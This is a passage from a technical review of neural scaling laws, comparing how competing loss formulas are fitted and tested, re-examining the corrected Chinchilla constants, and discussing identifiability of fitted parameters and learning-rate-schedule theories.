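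Bryant and Liu also report that all 16 wins are statistically significant, but this depends partly on how many resamples they drew. They count how often their formula beats the best rival across the 200 resamples and test whether the share differs from half. For example, the saturating formula beat the Muennighoff formula 62% of the time on the runs with a 2020-style schedule that used the most compute. That share is significant with 200 resamples but would not be with 20, and with enough resamples even 51% would be significant. The test measures how precisely they know the win rate on these particular runs, not how often the formula would win on new ones.

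### Why the Farseer formula wins in one paper and loses in another

In Bryant and Liu's tests on the Farseer formula's own grid, the formula had about a third of the additive formula's error on the runs that used the most compute. This agrees with what Li and colleagues reported when they introduced it. Videau and colleagues got a different result on the same grid and on their own SK-Grid. The table gives their average percentage errors, first for the additive formula and then for the Farseer formula. The L-shaped sets contain only the low-compute edges of each grid.

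| Held-out runs | Farseer grid, full fit | Farseer grid, L-shaped fit | SK-Grid, full fit | SK-Grid, L-shaped fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, inside the grid | 0.77 / 1.73 | 2.51 / 1.81 | 0.81 / 1.66 | 2.19 / 0.82 |
| Larger models | 1.48 / 2.37 | 4.32 / 2.07 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 6.09 / 1.19 |
| More data | 1.98 / 4.13 | 3.29 / 2.52 | 1.44 / 4.45 | 3.63 / 2.66 |
| Larger models and more data | 2.46 / 2.43 | 9.82 / 2.37 | 5.17 / 3.98 | 14.63 / 4.64 |

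The Farseer formula loses six of the eight comparisons with a full grid but wins all eight with an L-shaped set. It also wins, with an error of 0.80% against 2.34%, when Videau and colleagues hold out the runs that used the most compute at each ratio of tokens to parameters. So the choice of which runs to fit and which to hold out explains part of the conflict, even within one paper.

However, the full-grid errors probably come from the optimiser. Bryant and Liu found constants for this formula that fit 400 Farseer runs with an RMSE$_{\log}$ of 0.004. Even if all the error were concentrated in the 302 runs that Videau and colleagues used for fitting, the average error on those runs would be less than 0.5%. A fit that misses by 1.73% inside the same grid is therefore much worse than the best fit the formula can give.

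Two other results also suggest that the fits were poorly optimised. First, on SK-Grid, the error inside the grid was twice as large after a fit to the whole grid as after a fit to its edges, and the Farseer project's separate runs on code show a similar pattern (0.89% against 0.53%). Adding data from the region being predicted shouldn't increase the error there if the fit is well optimised. Second, the results varied widely between repeated fits. For the far runs on the Farseer grid, the standard deviation was 1.93 percentage points, ten times that of the additive formula.

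Videau and colleagues deliberately used the same optimiser for every formula, with 2,000 restarts, so that differences in accuracy would reflect the formulas and not the fitting. But using the same optimiser favours the formulas that are easiest to fit. Videau and colleagues also tried the staged procedure that Li and colleagues had designed for the Farseer formula, and found no significant improvement except when predicting runs with more data, where it "only matched Skaling". The Skaling law's error in that test was 0.88% on the Farseer grid. If the match held there, changing the fitting method reduced the Farseer formula's error from twice the additive formula's to less than half of it.

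The number of restarts doesn't explain the difference between the papers. Bryant and Liu used only 200 restarts for this formula and 30 for the others, while Li and colleagues failed to get a good direct fit from more than 30,000. The range of starting values, the bounds on the constants and the scaling of the inputs may matter more, but nobody has tested them separately.

The large-run tests also differ. Li and colleagues report on six runs. The other two teams use seven, but Bryant and Liu first fitted the formulas to 400 runs and Videau and colleagues to 302, leaving out the largest models and datasets. Bryant and Liu's seven large runs are only 1.7 to 5.4 times beyond the fitted range in compute, close enough that even the pure power law in the two-curve example would be nearly right. Still, the additive formula's error is similar in the two papers that give a percentage, at 2.68% and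 2.46%. The results conflict only for the formula that is hard to fit.

The Farseer formula scores very poorly on digits and photographs for another reason. Bryant and Liu gave it the total number of examples the model had processed, while the additive formula apparently received the number of different examples. When a network sees the same few digits thousands of times, the total is a poor measure of how much there was to learn. Without its overfitting term, the only one that contains the number of different examples, Bryant and Liu's own formula fits the digits almost as badly as Farseer (0.750 against 0.778).

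The additive formula may also have been at a disadvantage, because both papers set the Huber threshold at 0.05, fifty times the usual value, which may make forecasts of large runs worse. On the far Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues improved the forecasts more by refitting the additive formula with another method than by replacing it with the Skaling law.

Nearly every paper that introduces a formula reports that it beats the others, which can happen without bad faith. Researchers keep working on a fit when their own formula looks worse than it should, but have less reason to be suspicious when a rival's does. Bryant and Liu, for example, worked out rescaled inputs and a numerically stable calculation for their own formula.

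### What a fair test would need

The first requirement is evidence that each fit has converged. Researchers could report the penalty each formula reached, add restarts until the penalty stops falling, and include any published constants among the starting points. A formula that contains another as a special case should fit the same runs at least as closely. Mlodozeniec and Frei's search can guarantee a nearly optimal fit for the additive formula, and they expect it to extend to many others. But its worst-case running time grows steeply with the number of constants, so guaranteeing a nearly optimal fit for a formula with nine constants may be impractical.

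Each formula should also be tested in its original form, with the same information about every run. Ideally, the researchers who proposed it would fit it, or at least approve the fit, and submit predictions before seeing the held-out losses. Choices such as the number of breaks should be made on a separate set of runs, because a researcher who picks the version that does best on the final test has in effect fitted it to that test.

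The results should cover a range of compute gaps, including some of a factor of 100 or more. This need not require new training, because compute on the Farseer grid varies by a factor of about 2,600. A researcher could fit only the runs below $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations and predict the rest. But even the largest runs on the grid are small by current standards, so the formula that predicts them best might not predict best at the scale of a new model.

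Bryant and Liu already use moving cut-offs to put error bars on their forecasts. They sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the 40% that used the least, predict the rest and record the errors. They repeat this, raising the cut-off by five percentage points each time, until it passes 85%. The middle 90% of the recorded errors gives a range for the next forecast. This range captures systematic errors that refitting to resampled runs would miss, but it assumes the next forecast is like the earlier ones, so it is much less reliable for forecasts that extrapolate much further. Reporting the errors by distance from the cut-off would show how quickly each formula's forecasts get worse.

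Finally, the test needs more large runs than the usual three to seven, and repeats of some of them with different seeds to show how much of the remaining error is noise. If two formulas both have errors about as large as the differences between repeats, a slightly smaller error is not a reason to choose one over the other.

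## Do the fitted parameters mean what they are said to mean?

Two fits of the same formula can give the same forecast but different explanations of the loss. In one, most of the avoidable loss may come from a shortage of text, and in the other, from a shortage of parameters. The best-documented case is the Chinchilla formula, whose published constants turned out to be wrong.

### The Chinchilla constants, refitted

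Hoffmann and colleagues published their constants and a chart of their runs, but not the numbers behind the chart. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered many of those numbers for *Chinchilla Scaling*. The chart was a vector graphic, which stores the exact position and colour of every point. A point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats.

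They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs. Five of these had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and very high losses, up to 70% above those of runs with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their main fit but also report a fit that includes them. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Constant | Original | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
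| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| $A$ | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

Two mistakes explain the difference from the original. One was that the 2022 paper rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a run with 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term by 13% and accounts for most of the visible misfit.

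The other mistake was in the optimisation. The original code averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. The average was so small that it triggered the optimiser's stopping rule before the search reached the minimum. A lead author on the 2022 paper has confirmed this.

Early stopping also made the error bars too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled runs, but each refit stopped close to where it started, so nearly all the refits gave similar values. The published interval for the size exponent $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The corrected 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have needed some 600,000 training runs. A later extraction of the same chart, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification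 of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), gives an interval 0.045 wide, centred on about 0.50.

The correction brought the formula's allocation advice into line with the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper. The size exponent rose from 0.454 to 0.513, close to the 0.50 and 0.49 from those methods. The recommended ratio for a model like Chinchilla fell from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used. The earlier disagreement arose only because the optimiser had stopped too soon.

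### One forecast, several explanations

The table breaks down the predicted loss of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) under four sets of constants. The third row uses constants from Barkeshli and colleagues, who separately refit the formula to the 240 runs and got $E = 1.8172$, $A = 477.82$, $B = 2143.62$, $\alpha = 0.3473$ and $\beta = 0.3672$.

| Constants | Floor $E$ | Capacity term | Data term | Predicted loss |
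|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Refit, 240 runs | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.97 |
| Refit, all 245 runs | 1.890 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 2.01 |

Between the first row and the third, the forecast changes by less than 2%, but the floor rises by 0.13 nats and the data term falls by more than half. With the printed constants, two thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable loss comes from limited data. That share drops to about half with the refit, and to a third when the five odd runs are included. Measuring Chinchilla's loss could not show which split is right, because it would give only the total.

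The capacity term, by contrast, hardly changes. The runs evidently determine the effect of model size much more precisely than they determine how the rest of the loss divides between the data term and the floor.

(Under the refit, though, lowering the loss by 2% would take between four and five times the compute.)

### Why the constants trade off

With enough data, the term $B/D^{\beta}$ changes slowly, so over a limited range it looks much like a constant. The fit can then shift loss between this term and the floor, and make up most of the difference by adjusting $\beta$.

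The same thing happens with a single input. Take the invented curve from the previous section, $1.8 + 0.6\,x^{-0.155}$, and suppose that a researcher has runs from $x = 1$ to $x = 1{,}000$. Setting the floor at 1.70 or 1.85 instead, and choosing $A$ and $\alpha$ to match the curve as closely as possible, gives:

| $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 10$ | $x = 100$ | $x = 1{,}000$ | $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
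|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.694 | 0.121 | 2.394 | 2.225 | 2.098 | 2.001 | 1.830 |
| 1.80 | 0.600 | 0.155 | 2.400 | 2.220 | 2.094 | 2.006 | 1.870 |
| 1.85 | 0.554 | 0.180 | 2.404 | 2.216 | 2.092 | 2.010 | 1.896 |

Over the range of the runs, the wrong curves stay within 0.3% of the right one. A lower floor requires a larger $A$ and a slower decline, so the three constants change together. The exponent in the last row is almost 50% larger than the one in the first row. The researcher needs either very precise losses or a much wider range of $x$ to tell the curves apart.

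Another problem with $A$ and $B$ is that they describe runs nobody would train. $A$ is the capacity term for a model with one parameter, and $B$ is the data term for a run with one token. Real runs have billions of both, so a small change in an exponent causes a large change in its coefficient. If $\beta$ rises by 0.02, about one standard error, $B$ must rise by a factor of $(3 \times 10^{10})^{0.02}$, or about 1.6, to keep the data term the same for a run with 30 billion tokens. That increase is about as large as the standard error of $B$. This sensitivity also explains why the value of $B$ in *Chinchilla Scaling* differs from the original by a factor of five, yet the difference isn't statistically significant.

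### Sloppy models

The physicists Mark Transtrum and James Sethna and their colleagues call a model "sloppy" if the data determine a few combinations of its constants very precisely and leave others almost free. Much of the early work was on biochemical networks, whose models can have dozens of rate constants.

To test a model for sloppiness, a researcher calculates how much each prediction changes when the logarithm of each constant changes slightly. These derivatives form a matrix $J$, with one row per prediction and one column per constant. The eigenvalues of $J^{\mathsf{T}}J$ show how tightly the data constrain each independent combination of the constants. In a sloppy model, the eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude.

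For the curve in the middle row of the table, measured at the four values of $x$ from 1 to 1,000, the eigenvalues are about 13.6, 0.115 and 0.0014, each around a hundred times smaller than the one before. The uncertainty in each combination of parameters is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, so the least certain combination has about a hundred times the uncertainty of the most certain. In the least certain combination, $E$ and $\alpha$ rise while $A$ falls, which is how the constants change from row to row in the table.

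According to the theory, predictions can be precise even if every constant is poorly determined, as long as the predictions depend mainly on the well-determined combinations of constants. Predictions for runs similar to the fitted ones do, but a forecast for a far larger run depends more on the floor, and so on the poorly determined combination. The three curves in the table differ by at most 0.010 nats inside the fitted range and by 0.066 nats at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$.

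Mlodozeniec and Frei directly mapped the combination of parameters that the data constrain poorly. They generated ten artificial losses from a power law with a floor, then found every set of parameters that fitted them to within an average error of about 2%. The acceptable values of $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ formed a long, curved region. The curves these values produced were close together over the range of the data but diverged beyond it.

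That tolerance was generous, since the best fit was far closer, but a strict one can also leave a wide range. In their artificial example from the previous section, fits within 1% of the minimum penalty gave forecasts from 0.12 to 0.24. They built that example to be ambiguous, using two power laws with different exponents and 2% noise, so it is close to a worst case. However, their results on real data suggest that the problem is not limited to such cases. They leave open which features of a set of runs make the acceptable region wide or narrow.

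### Choices that move the values

If many sets of constants fit almost equally well, minor decisions can determine which set a researcher publishes. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* looked at how often papers describe those decisions. It covered 51 papers:

| What the paper provides | Papers |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
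| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| The measured losses or the trained models | 17 |

Most papers that report how many runs they fitted used fewer than 50, and one used four. Fifteen papers don't explain how they counted parameters or compute. So for most published constants, a reader can't repeat what Besiroglu and colleagues did for Chinchilla.

Whether the formula includes a floor has one of the largest effects on the fitted parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without one. Leaving it out nearly halved the size exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large, so the data clearly favour the floor in this case. Exponents from two papers can't be meaningfully compared if only one of them included a floor.

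The choice of runs can matter as much. The five odd runs are 2% of the Chinchilla data, but including them raises $\beta$ from 0.366 to 0.452, an increase of more than four of its original standard errors. It also raises the size exponent from 0.51 to 0.57. (The table in *Chinchilla Scaling* lists 0.512 for both fits, but the constants next to it give 0.567 for the fit that includes the five runs.) Resampling the data after removing those runs would not have revealed this sensitivity, because resampling measures only the uncertainty that remains once the runs have been chosen.

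### What a meaningful constant should survive

A constant that represents something real about language or training should be stable across refits and agree with any independent measurement of the same quantity. It should also stay the same when the researcher changes something that doesn't affect that quantity.

On the Chinchilla data, $\alpha$ is stable, staying between 0.339 and 0.348 in every fit above, even the one that stopped early. $B$ is clearly unstable, and $E$ and $\beta$ are in between.

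But $\alpha$ is less stable when the definition of model size changes, for example when a researcher leaves out the embedding parameters. If the capacity term is a power law in the full count, its apparent slope in the reduced count is $\alpha$ times the fraction of parameters that remain, or about $0.62\,\alpha$ for the smallest Chinchilla model and $0.99\,\alpha$ for the largest. A single fitted exponent averages over these slopes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in Pearce and Song's work, including the embeddings raised the size exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. So the exponent in a statement such as "the loss falls as $N^{-0.34}$" depends partly on which parameters are counted.

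The value of $E$ also depends on its units, because the loss floor per token changes with how finely the tokenizer splits the text. Only the floor per character or per byte could be a property of the text alone.

### A floor that depends on the optimiser

The noisy quadratic system allows a sharper test of invariance, because Li and Maddison fitted it to two sets of runs that used the same model family and the same text. One set used plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and the other used Adam with a falling rate. Li and Maddison define $E$ as the best loss achievable in the model family, which is the loss of an ideal predictor if the family can represent any function. Either way, $E$ should not depend on the optimiser.

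| Fitted constant | Plain descent, constant rate | Adam, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, $E$ | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| Loss in the first direction, $P$ | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Decline of that loss, $p$ | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Decline of the curvature, $q$ | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Decline of the noise, $r$ | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Some of these differences are reasonable. Adam takes relatively larger steps along flat directions, which makes the curvatures look more alike, so $q$ should be smaller. But no similar effect explains why the unpredictable part of the text falls by more than half.

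The likelier explanation is the same trade-off as before. Ignoring noise, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after unlimited training is approximately

$$E + \frac{P}{p-1}\,N^{-(p-1)}.$$

For 100 million parameters, the constants in the first column give $1.12 + 2.66 = 3.78$, and those in the second give $0.45 + 3.29 = 3.74$. The floors differ by 0.67 nats and the totals by 0.04. The totals agree more closely than the precision of the constants justifies, since rounding $p$ to two decimals could shift either total by 0.3 nats or more. Still, the example shows how easily a larger capacity term can offset a lower floor.

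With $p$ this close to 1, the capacity term also falls very slowly. Halving it takes a model about 140 times as large with the constants in the first column, and about 320 times as large with those in the second. The largest models in the experiment, with 2 billion parameters, still had losses far above either floor, so both values of $E$ are long extrapolations. Li and Maddison give no error ranges for the constants, and the uncertainty may be large enough to cover both values of $E$. In that case the two floors don't conflict, but we can't learn much about the text from either.

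The irreducible loss $E$ apparently depends on architecture as well. According to *(Mis)Fitting*, Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better architectures lower only the irreducible loss. If $E$ were the entropy of the text, it would be the one constant that a better architecture could not lower.

### One data exponent or many?

The additive formula assumes that the data exponent $\beta$ is the same for every model size. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6 (see the section on flexible curves). After they removed two extreme values, the average was 0.41 and the standard deviation was 0.085.

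That is weaker evidence against a single $\beta$ than it looks, because identifiability is a problem here too. Hoffmann and colleagues list 50 models, so there are only about five runs per size, and each separate fit has three constants. With so few points, a fit that slightly overestimates the floor also overestimates the exponent. This would scatter the fitted exponents even if every model shared one true exponent, and the two extreme values suggest that it caused some of the scatter.

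Barkeshli and colleagues' own experiments with two-layer transformers support this more cautious reading. The data exponent stayed between 0.48 and 0.55 across model sizes, with a standard deviation of 0.022. The exponent for model size varied more, from 0.29 to 0.46, depending on the amount of data. The Farseer grid is better evidence against a single $\beta$, because its data exponent changed smoothly with model size instead of scattering. Even there, the exponent estimated for each size depends on the floor that goes with it.

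### Checking against the data itself

Barkeshli and colleagues object to reading $E$ as the entropy of natural text. They argue that this entropy has no intrinsic definition, because no true probability distribution generates language. Someone could define it for a particular collection of text and context length, but $E$ would then describe that setup. For example, $E$ is higher for a model that sees only the last 50 tokens than for one that sees several thousand.

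Their own estimates illustrate the difficulty. They roughly estimate the entropy of their web text as 3.18 nats per token, the smallest floor in their separate fits. When they fit the additive formula to two-layer transformers trained on the same kind of text, $E$ is 2.80.

Artificial data allows a cleaner test because the researcher knows the probabilities. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks, in which each token is a point in a network and the next token is one of its neighbours, chosen at random. The ideal strategy is to count how often each step occurs. They show that the excess loss of a learner that does this falls as $1/D$, so the data exponent is 1.

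The transformers did worse, with an average data exponent of 0.75 on a network of about 8,000 points and 0.68 on one of 1,000. The exponent therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

The same experiment weakens a popular explanation of scaling laws, that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in text, such as the one in word frequencies. These random walks contained no power laws, but the loss still followed one. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence for the explanation, though the explanation could still be right for language.

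Exponents do carry some information about the data. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on a series of increasingly realistic texts, keeping the training setup the same:

| Training text | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each word depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

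As the text becomes more complex, extra parameters bring slower improvement, while the data exponent changes much less. The size exponent thus responds to a real property of the text. But it also responds to the training setup. On real web text it was about 0.5 with one scheme for scaling the initial weights and learning rates, and 0.35 with the standard scheme. (The two experiments also differed in context length and batch size, so the scheme may not explain the whole difference.)

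The noisy quadratic system agrees no better with outside measurements. Its fitted curvature exponents, 0.70 and 0.59, are well below the roughly 1 that Meterez and colleagues measured. But the models and optimisers were different, and nobody has yet measured the curvature and fitted the formula on the same runs.

### Useful without being facts about language

A developer may reply that none of this matters much, because the formula is there to recommend a model size. $E$ does not affect that recommendation, since it drops out when the developer minimises the loss. $A$, $B$ and the exponents matter only through the recommendation they jointly produce, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this recommendation changes little under many errors in the inputs. On this view, the constants have to be right only in combination, for one recipe and one range of scale.

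That is a good defence of the formula as a planning tool, and the Chinchilla episode partly supports it. The paper's constants were wrong, but the team's model was close to the optimum of the corrected fit. However, the team had two other methods to rely on. A developer using only the published formula would have trained a model less than half that size.

The defence is also weaker for longer extrapolations. For budgets of $10^{26}$ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their refit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. If a developer wants only the ratio, *(Mis)Fitting* suggests that it is often better to fit the best model size directly as a power law in compute. This requires fewer constants and doesn't involve the floor.

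Other uses do depend on the constants meaning what they are said to mean. Theorists have tested explanations of scaling against the published Chinchilla exponents, so an error caused by the optimiser stopping early could have counted as evidence for or against a theory. Anyone who takes $E$ as the limit of what language models can achieve, or who compares two datasets by their fitted values of $E$, is relying on the least stable part of the fit. Borrowing constants from another model family is similarly risky, as Choshen and colleagues' mixed results showed.

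Researchers could avoid some of the confusion by reporting the size of each term at a scale where they have data. Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrite the formula this way for their search, replacing each coefficient with the size of its term at the smallest run. For Chinchilla, the original and refitted values of $A$ are 406 and 478, but the two fits give capacity terms of 0.360 and 0.358 for a model with a billion parameters.

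## Does grounding the parameters in training dynamics improve forecasts?

A formula can have the right shape even if its constants are poorly determined. Supporters of grounded formulas hope that a model of training provides the right shape, so that forecasts stay accurate where a curve chosen for its fit would fail. Their main evidence is the noisy quadratic system, which had less than a third of the additive formula's error at a compute gap of about 1,000. But the noisy quadratic system also had more constants, was fitted to more runs and was compared with only one other formula, so the model of training may not explain its lower error.

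### What produced the noisy quadratic system's advantage

The number of constants is the weakest of these objections. Extra constants let a formula follow the fitted runs more closely, but this formula followed them less closely than the additive one did. The two were fitted to somewhat different runs, but when Li and Maddison gave the additive formula the extra runs, its error on the fitted runs rose only from 0.8 to 1.1, still well below this formula's 2.8. The poor fit suggests that the formula is rigid. Although it has up to eight constants, the model of training allows only certain shapes, and the small runs match none of them exactly. A rigid formula that forecasts well probably has something about the shape right, though this doesn't show that the shape had to come from a model of training.

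The extra runs, which varied the batch size, matter more. Leaving them out of the additive formula's fit was fair, but they could still explain the gain. Li and Maddison searched for the constants using only those extra runs in which halving the batch size, and so doubling the number of updates, still lowered the loss by at least 0.05 nats. In such runs, a shortage of updates limits the loss more than noise does. These runs show how loss falls with updates when model size and data stay fixed, which is harder to see in runs that trade size against data. Fitting to them could also improve an ungrounded formula with a term for batch size. The missing comparison is a fit of the noisy quadratic system without the extra runs.

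The most serious problem is that the noisy quadratic system was compared only with the additive formula. The coupled, saturating and broken formulas of earlier sections also beat the additive formula, and none of them contains a model of training. Part of the noisy quadratic system's advantage probably comes from two features it shares with some of these formulas, an interaction between size and training and a ceiling. It is hard to say how much, because most tests of the other formulas used much smaller compute gaps, where the noisy quadratic system also had little advantage. The Skaling law barely improved on the additive formula for the far Farseer runs, so it might not do well at a gap of 1,000.

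The small scale of the experiment mostly limits how far the result generalises, although the ceiling probably helped more at that scale.

The formula has one success and one failure outside the quantities it was built to fit. The success is the LayerNorm correction, whose rule Li and Maddison took from earlier work and for which they fitted no constant in the main experiment. Someone who only fitted curves would have seen the misfit at small batch sizes but would have had no reason to try this correction. The failure is that the formula exaggerates the effect of changing the learning rate.

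### Predicting a schedule that the formula has not seen

Learning-rate schedules allow many more tests of this kind. The additive formula has no term for the learning rate, so it needs a new fit for each schedule. A model of training should predict the effect of a new schedule. Li and Maddison give a version of their formula in which the learning rate can change at every step, but they fitted separate constants for each of their two combinations of optimiser and schedule.

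Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, looked for a formula that gives the loss at any step $t$ from the learning rates $\eta_1, \eta_2, \ldots$ up to that point. For a fixed model size, it is

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,\left(S_1(t) + S_W\right)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k)\left[1 - \left(1 + C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}\,S_k(t)\right)^{-\beta}\right].$$

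$S_k(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates from step $k$ to step $t$, and $S_W$ is the sum over the warm-up. The first two terms are a power law with a floor, but they use the summed learning rate in place of the number of tokens. A step at twice the rate moves the weights about twice as far, so the sum measures progress better than a count of steps. Two runs with the same sum end at similar losses, but a run whose rate has fallen during training ends somewhat lower. The last term accounts for this difference. Each cut in the rate gradually lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the cut.

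Luo and colleagues found the last term by experiment. In one run they trained at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for 8,000 steps, dropped it to $9 \times 10^{-5}$, and compared the loss with that of a constant-rate run at the same summed rate. They fitted two curves to the benefit:

| Steps after the drop | Power-law curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
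| 3,000 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 0.079 |

The exponential curve levels off within a few hundred steps. The measured benefit went on growing slowly, so they chose the power law.

For each of three model sizes, Luo and colleagues fitted the formula's seven constants to three loss curves: two from 24,000-step schedules, one constant and one cosine, and one from a 16,000-step schedule with a single drop in the learning rate. They then predicted curves for schedules three times as long, for drops of other sizes, and for schedules that hold the rate steady and lower it near the end. The table compares their percentage errors with those of the momentum law, a 2024 formula by Tissue and colleagues in which the benefit of lowering the learning rate arrives exponentially.

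| Model size | Average, momentum law | Average, multi-power law | Worst case, momentum law | Worst case, multi-power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 100 million | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 400 million | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

These errors are small. The average for the 25-million-parameter model is about 0.004 nats, while runs that differ only in random seed vary by about 0.001 nats. The law also predicted the loss under a learning-rate schedule that rose and fell in cycles, although Luo and colleagues had derived it for learning rates that only fall.

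Luo and colleagues also put the formula to a harder test by searching for the learning-rate schedule with the lowest predicted final loss and then training models with it. The new schedule beat the cosine schedule by more than 0.02 nats, and it also beat steady-then-falling schedules that they had tuned by trial and error. This is strong evidence for the formula, because such a search tends to pick schedules whose loss the formula underestimates. Searching with the momentum law, for example, produces a degenerate schedule.

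The multi-power law does not forecast the loss of bigger models, since its constants have to be refitted for each model size. It also gets less accurate at higher peak learning rates.

The multi-power law owes its success to curve fitting. The theory came afterwards, in a proof that gradient descent on a quadratic loss surface, with power laws in the curvature and the noise, produces nearly the same formula but without the factor $\eta_k^{-\gamma}$. Luo and colleagues suspect that changing the learning rate in a real network also changes the loss surface. That would be consistent with the noisy quadratic system's trouble with learning rates.

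The proof also implies that $L_0$, when fitted to a real model, is not an estimate of the entropy of text. In the proof, the lowest possible loss is zero and $L_0 = B\eta_0$, where $\eta_0$ is the peak learning rate. All of $L_0$ is noise, which disappears if the learning rate falls to zero and training goes on long enough. For a real model, $L_0$ would contain both this noise and the irreducible loss.

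### Deriving the schedule's effect

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, started from the theory. Kernel regression predicts a number from a fixed set of features, and their version is equivalent to the linear regression described earlier, in which feature $n$ has variance $n^{-q}$ and accounts for a share $n^{-p}$ of the target. Let $t$ be the summed learning rate and $g$ the learning rate divided by the batch size. Up to constant factors, and under some conditions on $p$, $q$ and the noise, they proved that

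$$L - E \approx N^{-(p-1)} + e(t) + \int_0^t \kappa(t-z)\left[e(z) + \sigma^2\right] g(z)\,dz,$$

$$e(t) = (1+t)^{-(p-1)/q}, \qquad \kappa(t) = (1+t)^{-(2-1/q)}.$$

The first two terms are the same as in the additive formula, with the summed learning rate in place of data. The integral adds up the noise. At time $z$, training adds noise in proportion to $g(z)$, partly from the remaining error and partly from noise in the targets, which has variance $\sigma^2$. The forgetting kernel $\kappa$ gives the share of that noise still present at time $t$. By the end of a run, the early noise has mostly faded but the recent noise has not, which is why finishing at a low learning rate helps.

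Integration by parts turns this integral over learning rates into one over cuts in the rate, and the result is nearly the multi-power law. The theory therefore explains a formula that other researchers had found by trial and error. It also predicts that, if the noise from the targets dominates, the benefit of a cut approaches its full value as a power law with exponent $1 - 1/q$. Luo and colleagues found that an exponent of 0.4 worked well, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 1.7. That is well above the other estimates of the curvature exponent, which run from 0.59 to about 1. The constants in these formulas are therefore not yet consistent with each other, although the models and optimisers differ, and the link between the exponents holds only if the noise is proportional to the curvature.

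In this theory, the data exponent depends on the learning-rate schedule. With the best peak learning rate and a large enough model, a constant schedule gives an exponent of $(p-1)/(p-1+q)$. Holding the rate steady and then lowering it gives $(p-1)/p$ if $p$ is at least $q$, ignoring logarithms. For $p = 1.75$ and $q = 1.5$, the two exponents are 0.33 and 0.43. Two developers using these different schedules would therefore correctly report different data exponents, even with the same text and the same kind of model.

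Li, Chen and colleagues proved the formula only for regression. They also used it to fit and predict loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, but for those models they took only the formula's form from the theory and estimated its constants from the curves.

### When every model follows the same curve

The formulas in the last two sections mostly describe one model size at a time. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared loss curves across sizes. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on small images turned into sequences, and gave each model its compute-optimal amount of data. When they plotted the reducible loss, divided by its final value, against the fraction of training completed, the curves of all the models fell on top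 of one another. They call this scaling collapse.

The additive formula already implies this for a constant learning rate. At the compute-optimal point the capacity and data terms stand in the ratio $\beta : \alpha$. After a fraction $x$ of training, the data term is larger than at the end by a factor of $x^{-\beta}$, so the normalised loss is

$$\frac{L(x) - E}{L(1) - E} = \frac{\alpha\,x^{-\beta} + \beta}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

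Model size cancels out, so with the original Chinchilla exponents, every model's reducible loss at the halfway point is 12% above its final value. The Skaling law also implies collapse, because raising the sum to a power $k$ raises the normalised curve to the same power. Collapse therefore can't help us choose between those two formulas, and it doesn't explain where power laws come from, since the derivation assumes them.

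It is still useful as a diagnostic. When Qiu and colleagues increased the data exponent of their chess models from 1.02 to 1.2, so that larger models trained for too long, the final losses got only slightly worse but the curves visibly separated. The test is sensitive because, when the learning rate falls to zero, dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels most of the noise that the run has built up. For as much as the last half of training, the normalised curves of different models then differ by less than the ordinary losses of repeated runs do.

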